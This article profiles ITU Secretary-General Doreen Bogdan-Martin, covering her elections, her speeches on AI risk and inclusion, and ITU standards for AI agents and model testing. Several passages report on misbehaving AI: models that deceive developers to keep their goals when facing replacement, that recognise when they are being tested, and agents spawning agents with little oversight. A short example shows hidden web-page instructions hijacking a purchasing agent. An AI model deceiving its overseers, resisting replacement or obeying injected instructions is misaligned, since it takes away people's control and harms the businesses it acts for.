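# Doreen Bogdan-Martin: her elections, her leadership of the ITU and her views on AI

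## The ITU and Bogdan-Martin's elections in 2022 and 2026

Doreen Bogdan-Martin is an American telecommunications official who has led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, since January 2023. She is the agency's first female Secretary-General. On 12 November 2026 the ITU's member states re-elected her to a second four-year term. The ITU holds a yearly summit on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva and publishes technical standards for AI. This work has involved her in the international argument over who should govern AI.

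The ITU dates from 1865, when governments needed common rules for telegraph lines that crossed their borders. It became a specialised agency of the UN in 1947 (ITU, 2022). Only its 194 member states can vote, but some 900 companies, universities and other organisations are also members and take part in the technical work.

The ITU divides that work among three sectors, each with a permanent office, or bureau, under its own director. The Radiocommunication Bureau serves the conferences where states share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits, so that one country's transmitters do not interfere with another's. The Telecommunication Standardization Bureau supports the study groups of government and industry experts who write technical standards. The Telecommunication Development Bureau helps developing countries build networks, train people and choose their regulations. Under the ITU constitution,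 the Radio Regulations bind every member state, but ITU standards, including those on AI, are called Recommendations and are voluntary unless a state or a contract makes them binding.

### What the Secretary-General can decide

The ITU has five elected officials, according to its guide to the elections: the Secretary-General, a deputy and the three bureau directors. Most UN agencies elect only their head. Bogdan-Martin therefore works with directors she did not choose, who were elected by the same states as she was. She controls the General Secretariat and manages its staff and money. She is also the ITU's legal representative, coordinates the sectors and chairs a committee of the five elected officials. She prepares the material the states use to draw up the ITU's strategic plan, which gives her some influence over the agenda.

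Member states have the final say in the ITU. Every four years their Plenipotentiary Conference sets general policy, approves the strategic plan, limits spending and elects the leaders. Between conferences, a Council of 48 states governs in its place, and the Secretary-General answers to the Council for administration and finance. She has no vote and cannot adopt a standard, allocate a frequency or widen the ITU's mandate. The mandate on AI comes from Resolution 214 of the 2022 conference, and the United States proposed changing that resolution in 2026. The Secretary-General also may not take instructions from any government, including the one that nominated her.

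A dispute over the venue of the 2026 conference shows how this works. The states had planned to meet in Doha, but by that spring the security situation in the region had put the plan in doubt. Bogdan-Martin's staff monitored the situation with Qatar and the UN's security department and wrote a report. She could not choose the venue herself. She had to ask for an extraordinary session of the Council, which met on 25 August, according to RCC (2026), a regional association of communications administrations. The alternative was to meet in Geneva in January 2027, but the conference went ahead in Doha.

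She has more freedom in bringing people together, and AI for Good belongs to that side of the job. In March 2017, the ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, announced the first AI for Good summit (ITU, 2017). The idea had grown out of their earlier work together on an AI prize. The summit took place in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. Its main subject was the use of AI against poverty, hunger and disease, though ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017) also listed safe and ethical development among the summit's aims. More than 400 people came, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Fei-Fei Li. The ITU now organises the programme with over 50 other UN bodies and co-convenes it with the Swiss government. The ITU says the programme looks for useful applications of AI, trains people and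 arranges partnerships.

AI for Good began under Bogdan-Martin's predecessor, Houlin Zhao of China, while she was running the ITU's strategic planning department. In *Candidacy for the Post of Secretary-General*, Bogdan-Martin (2025) lists among her successes that she later turned it into the world's leading platform of its kind.

### Three decades inside the organisation

Bogdan-Martin started her career in 1989 at the US Department of Commerce, where she worked on international telecommunications policy and represented the United States at ITU meetings. In 1993 she moved to the ITU's Development Bureau, at first on secondment, and spent about fifteen years there, mostly on regulation. From 2008 to 2018 she headed strategic planning and membership, with about 80 staff. In that job she was also secretary to the Plenipotentiary Conference and the Council, so she worked for a decade with the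 delegations that would later vote on her candidacy.

In 2018 the member states elected her director of the Development Bureau and re-elected Zhao to a second term at the same conference, as MeriTalk's *ITU Re-Elects Zhao Secretary General* reported. She was the first woman to hold any of the five elected posts, according to Next TV's *Doreen Bogdan-Martin Elected First Woman Head of ITU*.

Two programmes from her years as director, 2019 to 2022, featured in both of her later campaigns or in the record she ran on. Giga, which the ITU runs with the UN children's fund UNICEF, works to connect schools to the internet. Partner2Connect collects pledges from governments and companies to pay for networks, equipment and training. Bogdan-Martin reports that Giga has connected schools in more than 40 countries, but this figure gives little idea of the scale because it doesn't show how many schools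 were connected. She also says that the bureau gained more than 50 new partnerships while she was director, worth nearly $15 million a year.

### Bucharest, 2022

Her only opponent for the top post was Rashid Ismailov, a former deputy minister of communications in Russia. He campaigned for a "human-centric" internet, according to 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board*. Russia and China wanted governments to have a larger role in running the internet, and to exercise it through the ITU.

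There is a serious case for that position. The ITU constitution opens by recognising "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication", and each member state has one vote, so Samoa's vote counts as much as that of the United States. The organisations that look after the internet's technical core work differently. One of them, ICANN, is the non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names and network addresses, and until 2016 it did so under a contract with the US government. To a government outside that arrangement, American talk of an internet free from state control could sound self-serving. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, writes that ending the contract "defanged" the charge that Washington controlled the internet. Fiona Alexander was the chief career official who managed the handover for the US government, and her choice of word suggests that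 the charge had some force while the contract ran.

The United States and its allies defended the multistakeholder model, in which governments, companies, engineers and civil society share decisions and no government can dictate them. Supporters point out that private firms and engineers build and run most of the network. They also fear that governments which censor at home would use a larger ITU role to make control of the internet more acceptable abroad. Capacity reported that US officials, including Secretary of State Antony Blinken, backed Bogdan-Martin because they believed she would oppose moves to put the internet under national governments. After the vote, Alan Davidson, then head of the US telecommunications agency NTIA, called the result a victory for all who care about "open, free, interoperable, and secure communications technology".

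Bogdan-Martin campaigned on a less divisive theme, meaningful connectivity, which means that people have a signal where they live, can afford a connection and have the skills to use it. She spoke of the 2.7 billion people who had no internet access, and said that the ITU "must evolve and sometimes break from old ways". Biden (2022) made the same case nine days before the vote, in *Statement by President Joe Biden on the ITU Secretary General Candidacy*. He wrote about connecting schools, digital tools for women and girls, and online health services, and asked all UN member states to vote for her. A delegate from a poor country could support this programme without siding with the United States or Russia on internet governance.

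Bogdan-Martin won on the first ballot on 29 September 2022, by 139 votes to 25. The official ITU result records 172 member states present and voting and a required majority of 83. The required majority was 83 rather than 87 because it was based on the 164 valid votes. ITU's *The election process explained* (2025) says that blank ballots count as abstentions, which the tellers exclude when they work out the majority. The other eight delegations cast blank or invalid ballots. She won 85 per cent of the valid votes. The ITU's press release that day gave her 139 "out of 172 votes cast", which includes those eight ballots and makes her share look like 81 per cent.

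The ballot was secret, and the explanations for the size of Bogdan-Martin's 2022 win all come from observers or from people with a stake in the result. Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) found that people in the industry had expected her to win, but by a smaller margin. Anthony Rutkowski, a former counsellor to two Secretaries-General, compared the vote with the 1959 election, which the American Gerald Gross won. Both winners had served for years inside the ITU, he said, and in both periods Russia had become "a kind of pariah nation". Rob Frieden, an emeritus professor of telecommunications and law at Penn State University, pointed to bloc voting by developing countries behind Brazil. Geoffrey Starks of the US Federal Communications Commission praised the resources that the whole US government had put into the campaign.

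Internet policy seems the weakest explanation for the size of the margin. China's views on the subject were close to Russia's, yet member states elected Zhao to two four-year terms, the second in 2018, which suggests that those views were not enough to defeat a candidate. By 2022, however, Russia had invaded Ukraine. Alexander also attributes the continued rejection of Russian candidates to the invasion.

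In the election for deputy at the same conference, Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania won 105 votes, or 60 per cent, against 59 for a South Korean candidate and 12 for a Samoan. This suggests that states were more willing to divide between candidates when no Russian was standing, but it is weak evidence because a race among three people divides votes differently from a race between two.

The war cannot fully explain her victory either, since Bogdan-Martin had won an ITU-wide election in 2018, more than three years before the invasion, and had since run the bureau whose services developing countries use most. Her experience would probably have made her the favourite against almost anyone, and the war probably made her margin much larger. Internet policy mattered most to the US government, and helps explain why it campaigned so hard.

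### Doha, 2026

The United States nominated her again on 10 November 2025, with a letter from Marco Rubio, President Trump's Secretary of State. She therefore had the support of a Republican administration after a Democratic one had nominated her the first time. She ran unopposed, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. On 12 November 2026 she received 164 of 173 votes in the only round, and the required majority was again 83, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026).

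The two candidates in Bucharest received 164 valid votes in total, coincidentally the same number that Bogdan-Martin received on her own in Doha. The same rule gives a threshold of 83 in both elections, so the nine remaining ballots in Doha must have been blank or invalid. With only one name on the ballot, those were the only ways for a delegation in the hall to withhold its support.

Bogdan-Martin had no opponent, so the vote itself is poor evidence of enthusiasm for her. The lack of a rival is better evidence, because incumbents could lose in Doha. Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe as director of the Development Bureau, in what Alexander calls a stunning upset, and became the second woman to win one of the five posts. The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy’s election heads to third round* (2026) reported that the election for deputy went to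 a third round. Adel Darwish of Bahrain eventually won. Seizo Onoe of Japan will head the Standardization Bureau and Eric Fournier of France the Radiocommunication Bureau.

Alexander welcomes the result, saying it leaves democratic nations in control of the ITU's leadership. Four of the five winners come from democracies, and the fifth is from Bahrain, a monarchy whose king appoints the government. No African holds any of the five posts, which is awkward for an agency whose development work matters so much to Africa. Russia again won nothing, while China and the United States both won seats on the Council and on the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the spectrum treaty.

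The new term runs from 1 January 2027 to the end of 2030. It will be her last as Secretary-General, because the rules allow only two terms in any one post. At her press conference in Doha she named three priorities: connecting the two billion people still offline, safe and resilient innovation, and a more agile ITU.

### The record she ran on

Most of the praise for her first term comes from her own candidacy paper, the government that nominated her, and Alexander, who used to work for that government. None of these sources is impartial, and some of their claims are better supported than others.

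The largest is about money for networks. Bogdan-Martin puts the commitments made through Partner2Connect at more than $80 billion. These are promises by companies and governments, and may not all lead to working connections. It is also hard to know how much of the money they would have spent anyway. Her foreword to a 2026 report gives the ITU's estimate of the cost of connecting everyone meaningfully by 2030 as $2.6 to $2.8 trillion. Even if all the pledged money were spent, it would cover about 3 per cent of that. The number of people offline fell during her term, from the 2.7 billion she cited in 2022 to the two billion she cited in Doha, but operators and governments build the networks, and the ITU's contribution cannot be worked out from the pledge total.

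Alexander credits her with a budget surplus, achieved through tighter spending controls and the use of AI in translation. Savings from AI translation are plausible for an agency that publishes in several languages. But Alexander gives no figure for the savings from either measure, and a surplus can come from doing less work as well as from better management. Some of the credit also belongs to the member states. A standing ITU decision instructs the Secretary-General and the bureau directors to make every effort to save and to report their savings, and the Council authorises how any surplus is used.

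The changes in oversight are easier to check. Bogdan-Martin lists a new oversight unit, an ethics charter, an ombudsman for staff and the return of timely external audits, which implies that audits had been late. At least the ombudsman is in place, since the ITU's record of the 2026 Council shows that she started work that January and introduced herself to the delegates. The same record includes a request for more funding for the body that represents staff, which Bogdan-Martin had agreed to. In her candidacy paper, Bogdan-Martin wrote "I delivered on my promise" to make the organisation fit for its purpose. She was more cautious in her address to the 2026 Council, where she spoke of "good progress" towards the highest standards of accountability and transparency.

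## What she says about AI: risk, inclusion and human control

Bogdan-Martin took office a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then she has set out her views on AI mostly in her yearly keynotes at the AI for Good summit. Her central argument has consistently been that AI could speed up work on disease, hunger and climate change, that rich countries will keep most of the benefit unless governments and companies deliberately spread it, and that people must stay in charge of what the systems do. But she has softened her position on regulation, and since 2025 she has also talked about systems that people may be unable to control.

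### Three futures, then three wishes

In *A call to action for inclusive, safe and responsible AI*, an article based on her July 2023 keynote, Bogdan-Martin described three possible futures. In the first, poverty, inequality and environmental damage all fall because governments have adopted global rules that keep AI safe and leave room for innovation. In the second, AI is unregulated and leads to social unrest, instability between countries and extreme economic disparity. In the third, AI brings breakthroughs in health care and energy, but wealthier countries take the gains because the safeguards are too weak and leave too many people out. She wanted the summit to work out which regulations the world needed straight away.

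The dangers she had in mind that year were social and economic. AZERTAC's *UN chief says regulation needed for AI to ‘benefit everyone’* reported that the dystopian future she described included lost jobs and an uncontrollable spread of disinformation. She also thought doing without AI was dangerous. According to TechInformed, she told the summit that only 12 per cent of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, its 2030 targets on poverty, health, climate and other issues, were on track, and that using AI to rescue them was now a responsibility.

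She returned to the three futures in April 2024, at a press briefing the ITU published as *AI for Good Virtual Media Roundtable* (2024). This time she put more weight on technical standards, which she called a prerequisite for effective guardrails. That suits the ITU, which can write standards but cannot regulate AI. Her point is also reasonable, since a law requiring companies to label AI-generated pictures, for instance, works better if everyone agrees on how to attach and read the label.

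The next month she sounded more worried. Amu TV quoted her as saying that it was the risks of AI, not the benefits, "that keep us all awake at night", and reported her complaint that too few people controlled the technology's development. In her keynote a day later, *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, she called herself an optimist and made three wishes: to use AI to rescue the development goals, to make innovation inclusive, and to make AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy. In discussing the third wish, she talked about deepfakes in a year of many elections, and about standards for watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that software can recognise it. She said generative AI had brought the world a step closer to human-level AI, but did not say what that would mean for safety. She said the real challenge was "to foster responsible AI without stifling innovation".

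Some of her evidence for the benefits is thin. She told the 2024 summit that AI could speed up progress on 70 per cent of the targets under the development goals. Earlier that month, in a message that appears beside her interview for the United Nations podcast *Awake at Night*, she had credited digital technologies in general with helping to achieve 70 per cent of them. In the interview she said that yields had risen by 200 per cent for farmers using Tolbi, a Senegalese platform that analyses farm data with AI. She didn't say how many farmers that was or what the comparison was.

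In the same interview, she said she was kept awake by the 2.6 billion people without internet access and by the misuse and "weaponization of AI". Asked for examples, she mentioned news reports of AI being used in current wars and cited UN Secretary-General António Guterres's view that AI should not be used to wage war. When the interviewer suggested that the big technology platforms were part of the problem, she agreed that they could be, but said they could also be part of the solution and that she was pressing them to work with the ITU on protecting children online.

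### 2025: the race to embed AI everywhere

In July 2025 she said that "the biggest risk we face isn't AI eliminating the human race", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). She saw a bigger risk in the race to put AI into everything before anyone understood the effects on people and the planet. Her examples included people mistaking a chatbot's fluent text for real meaning, becoming emotionally dependent on it, or letting it make important decisions for them.

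She then described AI prototypes that had learned to deceive their developers in tests to preserve their objectives. In such tests, researchers typically give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers mean to change or replace it, and watch whether it lies to protect the goal. Bogdan-Martin called the results "a chilling reminder" of what was at stake if people built systems they could not fully control.

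She gave no argument for ranking careless adoption above extinction. She could have argued that careless adoption is already happening and that governments can act on it now. But the two dangers are connected, because a system that deceives its developers can do the most damage where people have already given it control of hospitals, banks or power grids without understanding it. Her example of the prototypes is therefore a reason to worry about both.

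Later that month President Trump published a plan to cut AI regulation in the United States. In *Urgent need for 'global approach' on AI regulation* (Larson, 2025), an interview for the news agency AFP, Bogdan-Martin declined to comment on whether less regulation concerned her, saying she was still digesting the plan. She said the European Union, China and the United States each had an approach, and these needed to "dialogue". She called a global approach critical and said there was some urgency about getting the right framework, but that the world still had to work out "how much regulation, how little regulation, is needed".

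In 2023 she had attributed the second future she described to a lack of regulation, but by 2025 she treated the right amount of regulation as an open question. Larson noted that the Trump administration was backing her for a second term, which gave her an obvious reason not to criticise its plan. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since she was already warning against stifling innovation in 2024, under President Biden. By 2025 the large powers had also settled on different policies, so anyone who wanted them all to take part in the same discussion had reason not to rate those policies.

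She also told AFP that 85 per cent of countries had no AI policy or strategy. The figure comes from an ITU survey and covers only the members that replied, as she had said in her keynote that month. She had reported the same result in April 2024, when she said that 15 per cent of respondents had a policy. The figure was therefore at least fifteen months old by the time of the AFP interview, and many governments had been writing AI policies in the meantime.

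### The keynote of July 2026

Her speeches early in 2026 were about access. In February, at the Indian government's AI summit in New Delhi, she asked for standards, skills and solutions, and did not mention loss of control (*India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). On 6 July she helped open the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's new forum on AI policy. She named no particular risk in her remarks there (*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). She quoted Pope Leo XIV on the possibility of reaching "a set of basic agreements" despite differences, and promised the ITU's support.

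She was much more specific two days later, in her keynote *Together for AI for Good* (2026), which began with the harms. She said AI's electricity use was on track to more than double by 2030, and that AI was disrupting workforces and testing economies, security networks and people's health. Developed countries were adopting it more than twice as fast as developing ones, she added, while 2.2 billion people were still completely offline.

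She attributed this shift to AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as researching a question or building an application overnight. She called them an exciting step forward that could extend what people can do in science, education and health care. But she said agents might soon be able to edit their own code and build further agents "with little or no human oversight". She added that "some warn" the next AI system could be "the last one we are ever able to control", but did not say who they were or whether she agreed.

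Bogdan-Martin distinguished between two senses of agency. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to set in motion or to act, and she said AI systems increasingly have agency in that sense. In the full sense, she said, agency also includes judgement and moral responsibility, which belong to people. She therefore described human agency as the power "to decide whether, when, and how AI acts on our behalf". She told her audience to shape AI rather than fear it, by learning about it, working on a security standard or enacting a policy.

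This is persuasive as a statement about responsibility. If a hospital lets an AI system decide who gets treatment, the people who installed it are still answerable for the result, however independently the system works. Ordinary institutions can also act on it without waiting for a treaty, since a school or a court can refuse to hand a decision to an AI system.

Bogdan-Martin's claim that "technology only has agency if and when we humans decide to give it" is weaker as a description of how control works. A minute or two earlier, she had described agents that build other agents with hardly any oversight. A person who starts such a process decides once and may know nothing about the systems that follow. Her "we" also covers people with very different amounts of power. The companies that train the most capable models decide what to build and when to release it, while a teacher or a nurse mostly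 decides whether to use the result, if their employer allows a choice.

If people can decide whether and when AI acts for them, they can also decide that a system should wait until its makers understand it better. Bogdan-Martin has not drawn that conclusion. In two remarks she treated the pace of AI as something to adapt to. In 2023 she said that AI development "will not wait", and in 2025 she urged her audience to put AI at everyone's service however fast the technology moved.

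Her later statements in 2026 were more general. In an interview that GZERO Media (2026) produced with Microsoft, she said that the warnings about AI "are real", that the opportunities are too, and that it was time to move "from principles to practice". Her aim for the 2024 summit had been almost the same, to move from principles to implementation. When she opened the Doha conference on 9 November, three days before her re-election, she asked delegates to help countries deal with technologies that advance faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). The short report does not mention AI by name.

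### Why she counts exclusion as a harm

In her 2026 keynote, Bogdan-Martin gave the example of a pregnant woman who asks a popular chatbot about her swollen legs. If the woman asks in English, Bogdan-Martin said, the chatbot will probably warn her about pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. But if she asks in Kiswahili, it might give a different answer, or even tell her not to worry.

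This is because language models learn from text, and far more of it exists in English than in Kiswahili. A model may therefore have been trained on fewer medical explanations in Kiswahili, and its developers may have checked its answers in that language less carefully. Someone who speaks only Kiswahili has no easy way of noticing a wrong answer, because it can be as fluent as a right one.

The pregnant woman in Bogdan-Martin's example may stay at home because of what AI told her, which could leave her worse off than if she had missed out on AI altogether. In 2025 Bogdan-Martin gave a similar example from West Africa, where small farmers used an app that was supposed to diagnose sick livestock from pictures. The developers had trained it on foreign breeds, so it kept getting the diagnosis wrong. The farmers could see that the app was failing and stopped using it, but the pregnant woman may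 not find out that the AI was wrong until it is too late to treat her.

Bogdan-Martin's Kiswahili example is hypothetical. She described how the harm could happen, but she named no chatbot and cited no test that would indicate how often it does. The gap between languages probably also varies considerably between models.

People with no connection can also lose out, though the argument for this is more speculative. In April 2026 she warned a UN commission of a "Second Great Divergence" between the countries that shape AI and those that merely consume it. Economic historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when Western Europe pulled far ahead of Asia in wealth. According to her speech, *29th session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Sustainable Development* (2026), only 24 countries have the computing power to train AI models, and 33 have enough to run them. She said developing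 countries have half of the world's internet users but less than a tenth of its data centre capacity, and none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters. If AI makes firms and farms in rich countries much more productive, their competitors elsewhere could lose business without ever having used it. How much they lose depends on how large the gains are and how quickly AI spreads.

These figures also help explain the language gap, because a country that cannot train models has to use ones that foreign companies built mainly for other customers. But a country can get a model that works locally without training one from scratch. As an example of a solution, Bogdan-Martin cited Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who built a speech recognition system, adapted it to Kiswahili and made it run offline on cheap devices. His language model for health questionnaires won a competition that the ITU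 ran with Zindi, a platform for data science contests.

Bogdan-Martin praised a young engineer for making up for a weakness in commercial AI, but she did not ask the company behind the popular chatbot to test its medical advice in Kiswahili, or to warn users that it had not done so.

### What she measures and what she asks for

Most of the figures in her speeches are about access, which is the ITU's own field. They cover people offline, rates of adoption, computing power and national strategies. She gives a growth rate for electricity but no starting point, so her audience cannot tell how large the problem is. She has talked about jobs since 2023 but gives no figure and no estimate of who will lose work. Her main remedy is training, through programmes such as the ITU's AI Skills Coalition, but training helps displaced workers only if there are other jobs.

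She also speaks about children in general terms, though with more feeling than about any other subject. In 2026 she called their safety "a matter of absolute urgency" and said she felt the responsibility as a mother. In the UN podcast she recalled taking away her children's devices at night, only to find they had left an empty phone case on the charger. The ITU has had guidelines on protecting children online since 2010, but she admitted that they were hard to keep up to date.

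Guterres asked for much more at the opening of the Global Dialogue, two days before her 2026 keynote. UNOG Newsroom's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reported that he demanded no company release an AI system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. If a child shows signs of distress, he said, the system must stop and connect them to a human being. He also wanted every major AI company to publish how much carbon, water and land its systems use, and to run its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. Outsiders could often check whether a company had met these demands.

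Bogdan-Martin has made no comparable demand of AI developers in these speeches and interviews. She asks them to take part in the ITU's work, including its standards for identifying AI agents, and in 2025 she told users to demand that AI systems "be designed responsibly and transparently". She has not called for a binding international limit on AI or for developers to slow down. She came closest in 2023, when she spoke of enacting global governance frameworks, but she did not say what the rules should forbid.

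Her caution is clearest when compared with the findings of the Scientific Panel, the group of 40 experts that assesses the evidence on AI for the UN. According to UNOG Newsroom, the Panel warned in June 2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told the Global Dialogue that tests had shown the most advanced models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested.

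The warning Bogdan-Martin passed on was, if anything, more alarming than the Panel's, since it concerned the next system. But she attributed it to an unnamed "some", while the Panel presented its warning as its own finding. The Panel also covered deliberate misuse, which her 2026 keynote hardly mentioned. She said in that speech that the Panel had "laid its initial evidence on the table", but she didn't describe the evidence, which would have been a much better authority to quote than unnamed people.

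### Speaking for 194 member states

The head of the ITU has good reasons to be careful. The ITU's member states disagree about how far to regulate AI, so if she endorsed the European Union's approach, she would be criticising that of the United States, and vice versa. She also needs companies to come to her summit and to send engineers to write standards, and they have less reason to do so if she attacks them on stage.

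ITU politics give her another reason not to campaign for binding AI rules. Alexander sees the open battles over internet governance between democracies and Russia and China as fading, and notes that Europe and the Trump administration still cooperate in the agency despite their strained relations. Such a campaign could easily start a new fight. Until November 2026 she was also a candidate for re-election, backed by a government that wanted less regulation. The re-election reason no longer applies, because she cannot stand for the post again.

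Guterres answers to almost exactly the same governments, though, and he has been far blunter. He told the ITU Council in June 2024 that AI posed "extreme – and even existential – risks", according to UN Geneva (2024). But his position differs from hers in some ways. The UN Charter lets him bring threats to peace before the Security Council, so warning about world dangers is part of his job, and by July 2026 he was in the last months of his second term. Bogdan-Martin runs a technical agency with a narrower brief.

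This difference explains why she would avoid telling states which laws to pass. It explains "some warn" less well, because the states had set up the Scientific Panel through the General Assembly, and she could have repeated the panel's conclusion without proposing any rule.

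## Standards and training: what the ITU does about AI

Bogdan-Martin thinks technical standards can achieve some of what binding limits on AI would, though she has not asked for such limits. In her July 2026 keynote, she called a standard "how you take a value and build it into the way AI actually operates". A standard can do this if engineers turn the value into something a person or a program can check, and if the companies that build AI then follow the standard.

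### How a Recommendation is made and takes effect

An ITU standard starts as a written proposal that a government, company or other member submits to a study group. If the group accepts it, editors prepare a draft, and members revise it over several meetings until no serious objections remain. Study groups turn down few proposals. Study Group 17, which deals with security, accepted 71 of 78 at its June 2026 meeting, according to ITU (2026).

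Purely technical drafts usually go through a fast approval process. Once the study group consents to the text, members have a few weeks to comment, and the text takes effect if nobody raises a problem. Drafts that could affect regulation or policy take longer because the ITU must consult its member states. A government that objects at the final meeting can also block approval. In June, Study Group 17 approved ten texts through this slower process but failed to approve another, a set of guidelines for digital watermarking, which Bogdan-Martin had promoted in her 2024 keynote.

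The fast route can be quick by diplomatic standards. A member registered the proposal for F.748.44, a Recommendation on testing AI models, in June 2024. The study group consented to the text on 24 January 2025, and it took effect on 16 March, according to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). The process took nine months, during which AI companies released several generations of models.

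Voluntary standards gain force when governments copy them into regulations or buyers such as hospitals write them into contracts, because suppliers who ignore them then lose sales. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by requiring members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, another standards body, told the summit's visitors in July that following international standards gives a company credibility, access to markets and easier finance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

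All this is well established for plugs and phones but still mostly a prospect for AI. Bogdan-Martin's report to the ITU's governing Council on the agency's AI work, *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), names no law or public contract that relies on an ITU AI standard.

### What a certificate can prove

The best evidence for her claim is X.509, a standard from 1988. It sets the format for digital certificates, the small files that link a name to a cryptographic key. The issuer signs each certificate so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser checks that the certificate matches the bank's address, that it has not expired and that a trusted issuer signed it. The site must also prove that it holds the matching secret key, so copying the certificate is not enough to impersonate the site. ITU (2026) counts nine editions of X.509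 and says that finance, health care, transport and government services use it.

X.509 spread because banks and shops needed it, and other organisations did much of the work. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, adapted it for online use, and browser makers choose which certificate issuers to trust. The protection is also narrow. A fraudulent shop can get a valid certificate for its own address, so a secure connection does not show that the shop is honest.

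Bogdan-Martin wants something similar for AI agents, which she says "don't have phone numbers, passports or ID numbers". *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) describes in detail what an agent's certificate might contain. Raza Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted the design to the IETF, which has not adopted it.

His example is a purchasing agent that belongs to Samsung Electronics and has a certificate from a Korean issuer. Suppose the agent sends a supplier an order and offers to pay. The supplier's computer checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. The certificate names the agent's owner, lists the actions the agent may take and gives it a trust level from 0 to 4. If the agent's level is below 3, or its list of permitted actions does not include paying, the supplier must refuse.

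Sharif also provides for agents that create other agents, a possibility Bogdan-Martin raised in the same keynote. An agent can pass on only the permissions it has, and cannot give a new agent a higher trust level than its own. The certificate can include the address of a "kill switch", used to make the platform running the agent stop it.

These limits only work where somebody enforces them. Sharif designed the new fields so that older software can accept the certificate without processing them, which makes the scheme easier to adopt but means such software would ignore the limits. The issuer does not have to check that the listed permissions make sense for the agent. An agent could also create another agent with no certificate and use it on systems that don't require one.

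A certificate also cannot show that an agent will behave safely. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to order a thousand printers instead of ten, and Samsung's agent follows them. The certificate is genuine, the agent has permission to buy, and the supplier's checks all succeed. Samsung can find out which agent placed the order, and the supplier knows whom to bill. The standard provides the accountability Bogdan-Martin promised, but it does not prevent the mistake.

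### The focus group on agents

On 9 July 2026 the ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which reports to Study Group 17. Focus groups do preparatory work for standards but cannot approve them. In the group's terms of reference, the ITU calls identity alone "insufficient" and also asks when an agent "should be trusted to act".

The group will study whether X.509 can be adapted for agents. It will also look at ways to keep judging an agent after it has started work, for instance by comparing its actions with its usual behaviour, withdrawing trust when they differ, and calling in a human. This continued checking is closer to what Bogdan-Martin means by staying in control, but it is much harder to standardise because an agent's behaviour can change with each new task. Unusual behaviour may be a sign of danger or just of a new assignment. The terms of reference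 exclude AI governance, so the group would be the wrong place to decide whether agents should work in courts or hospitals.

Its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French technology company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea, according to Stokel-Walker. Debora Comparin of Thales and Amir Banifatemi are the co-chairs. The ITU scheduled the first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and the second for Geneva in January 2027 (ITU, 2026).

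Bogdan-Martin told the summit that the ITU was bringing experts together to develop "the identity layer of the age of artificial intelligence". Little of that layer exists yet. *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter from the ITU's Study Group 17 to the IETF, lists 25 pieces of work on agents. The group had started 17 of them that June and approved none at the meeting. It also asked the IETF to cooperate on a common identity system for agents and people, which seems wise because the ITU's X.509 certificate standard came into use on the web through an IETF profile.

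The ITU also has competition from the US standards agency NIST, which published its own plans in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST wants to adapt identity standards that companies already use and make an agent's actions traceable to the human who authorised them.

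### Testing models: F.748.44

F.748.44 is about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. It sets requirements for testing their understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes test sets that include multiple-choice and open questions at different levels of difficulty. Either software or people can mark the answers. The stated purpose is to make models comparable, so that developers can improve them and buyers can choose between them.

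The six headings do not include safety. Reliability and robustness come closest, since a model that gives wrong answers when a patient rewords a question can do harm. But a model could probably score well on all six and still help someone plan an attack, or deceive its developers as the prototypes in Bogdan-Martin's 2025 speech did. A broader framework, F.748.77, followed in December 2025 and also covers security, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*.

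The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* states that most AI benchmarks measure accuracy or speed and neglect safety in rare situations, long-term planning and influence on society. It also notes that an annual certificate soon becomes outdated when developers update their models every week.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute backed by the Chinese state, is leading the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system. The system's backers call it global public infrastructure for AI evaluation, Stokel-Walker reports, and at the July 2026 summit they launched an international initiative to develop it. CAICT already runs safety and security assessments in China, where companies register their models and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026).

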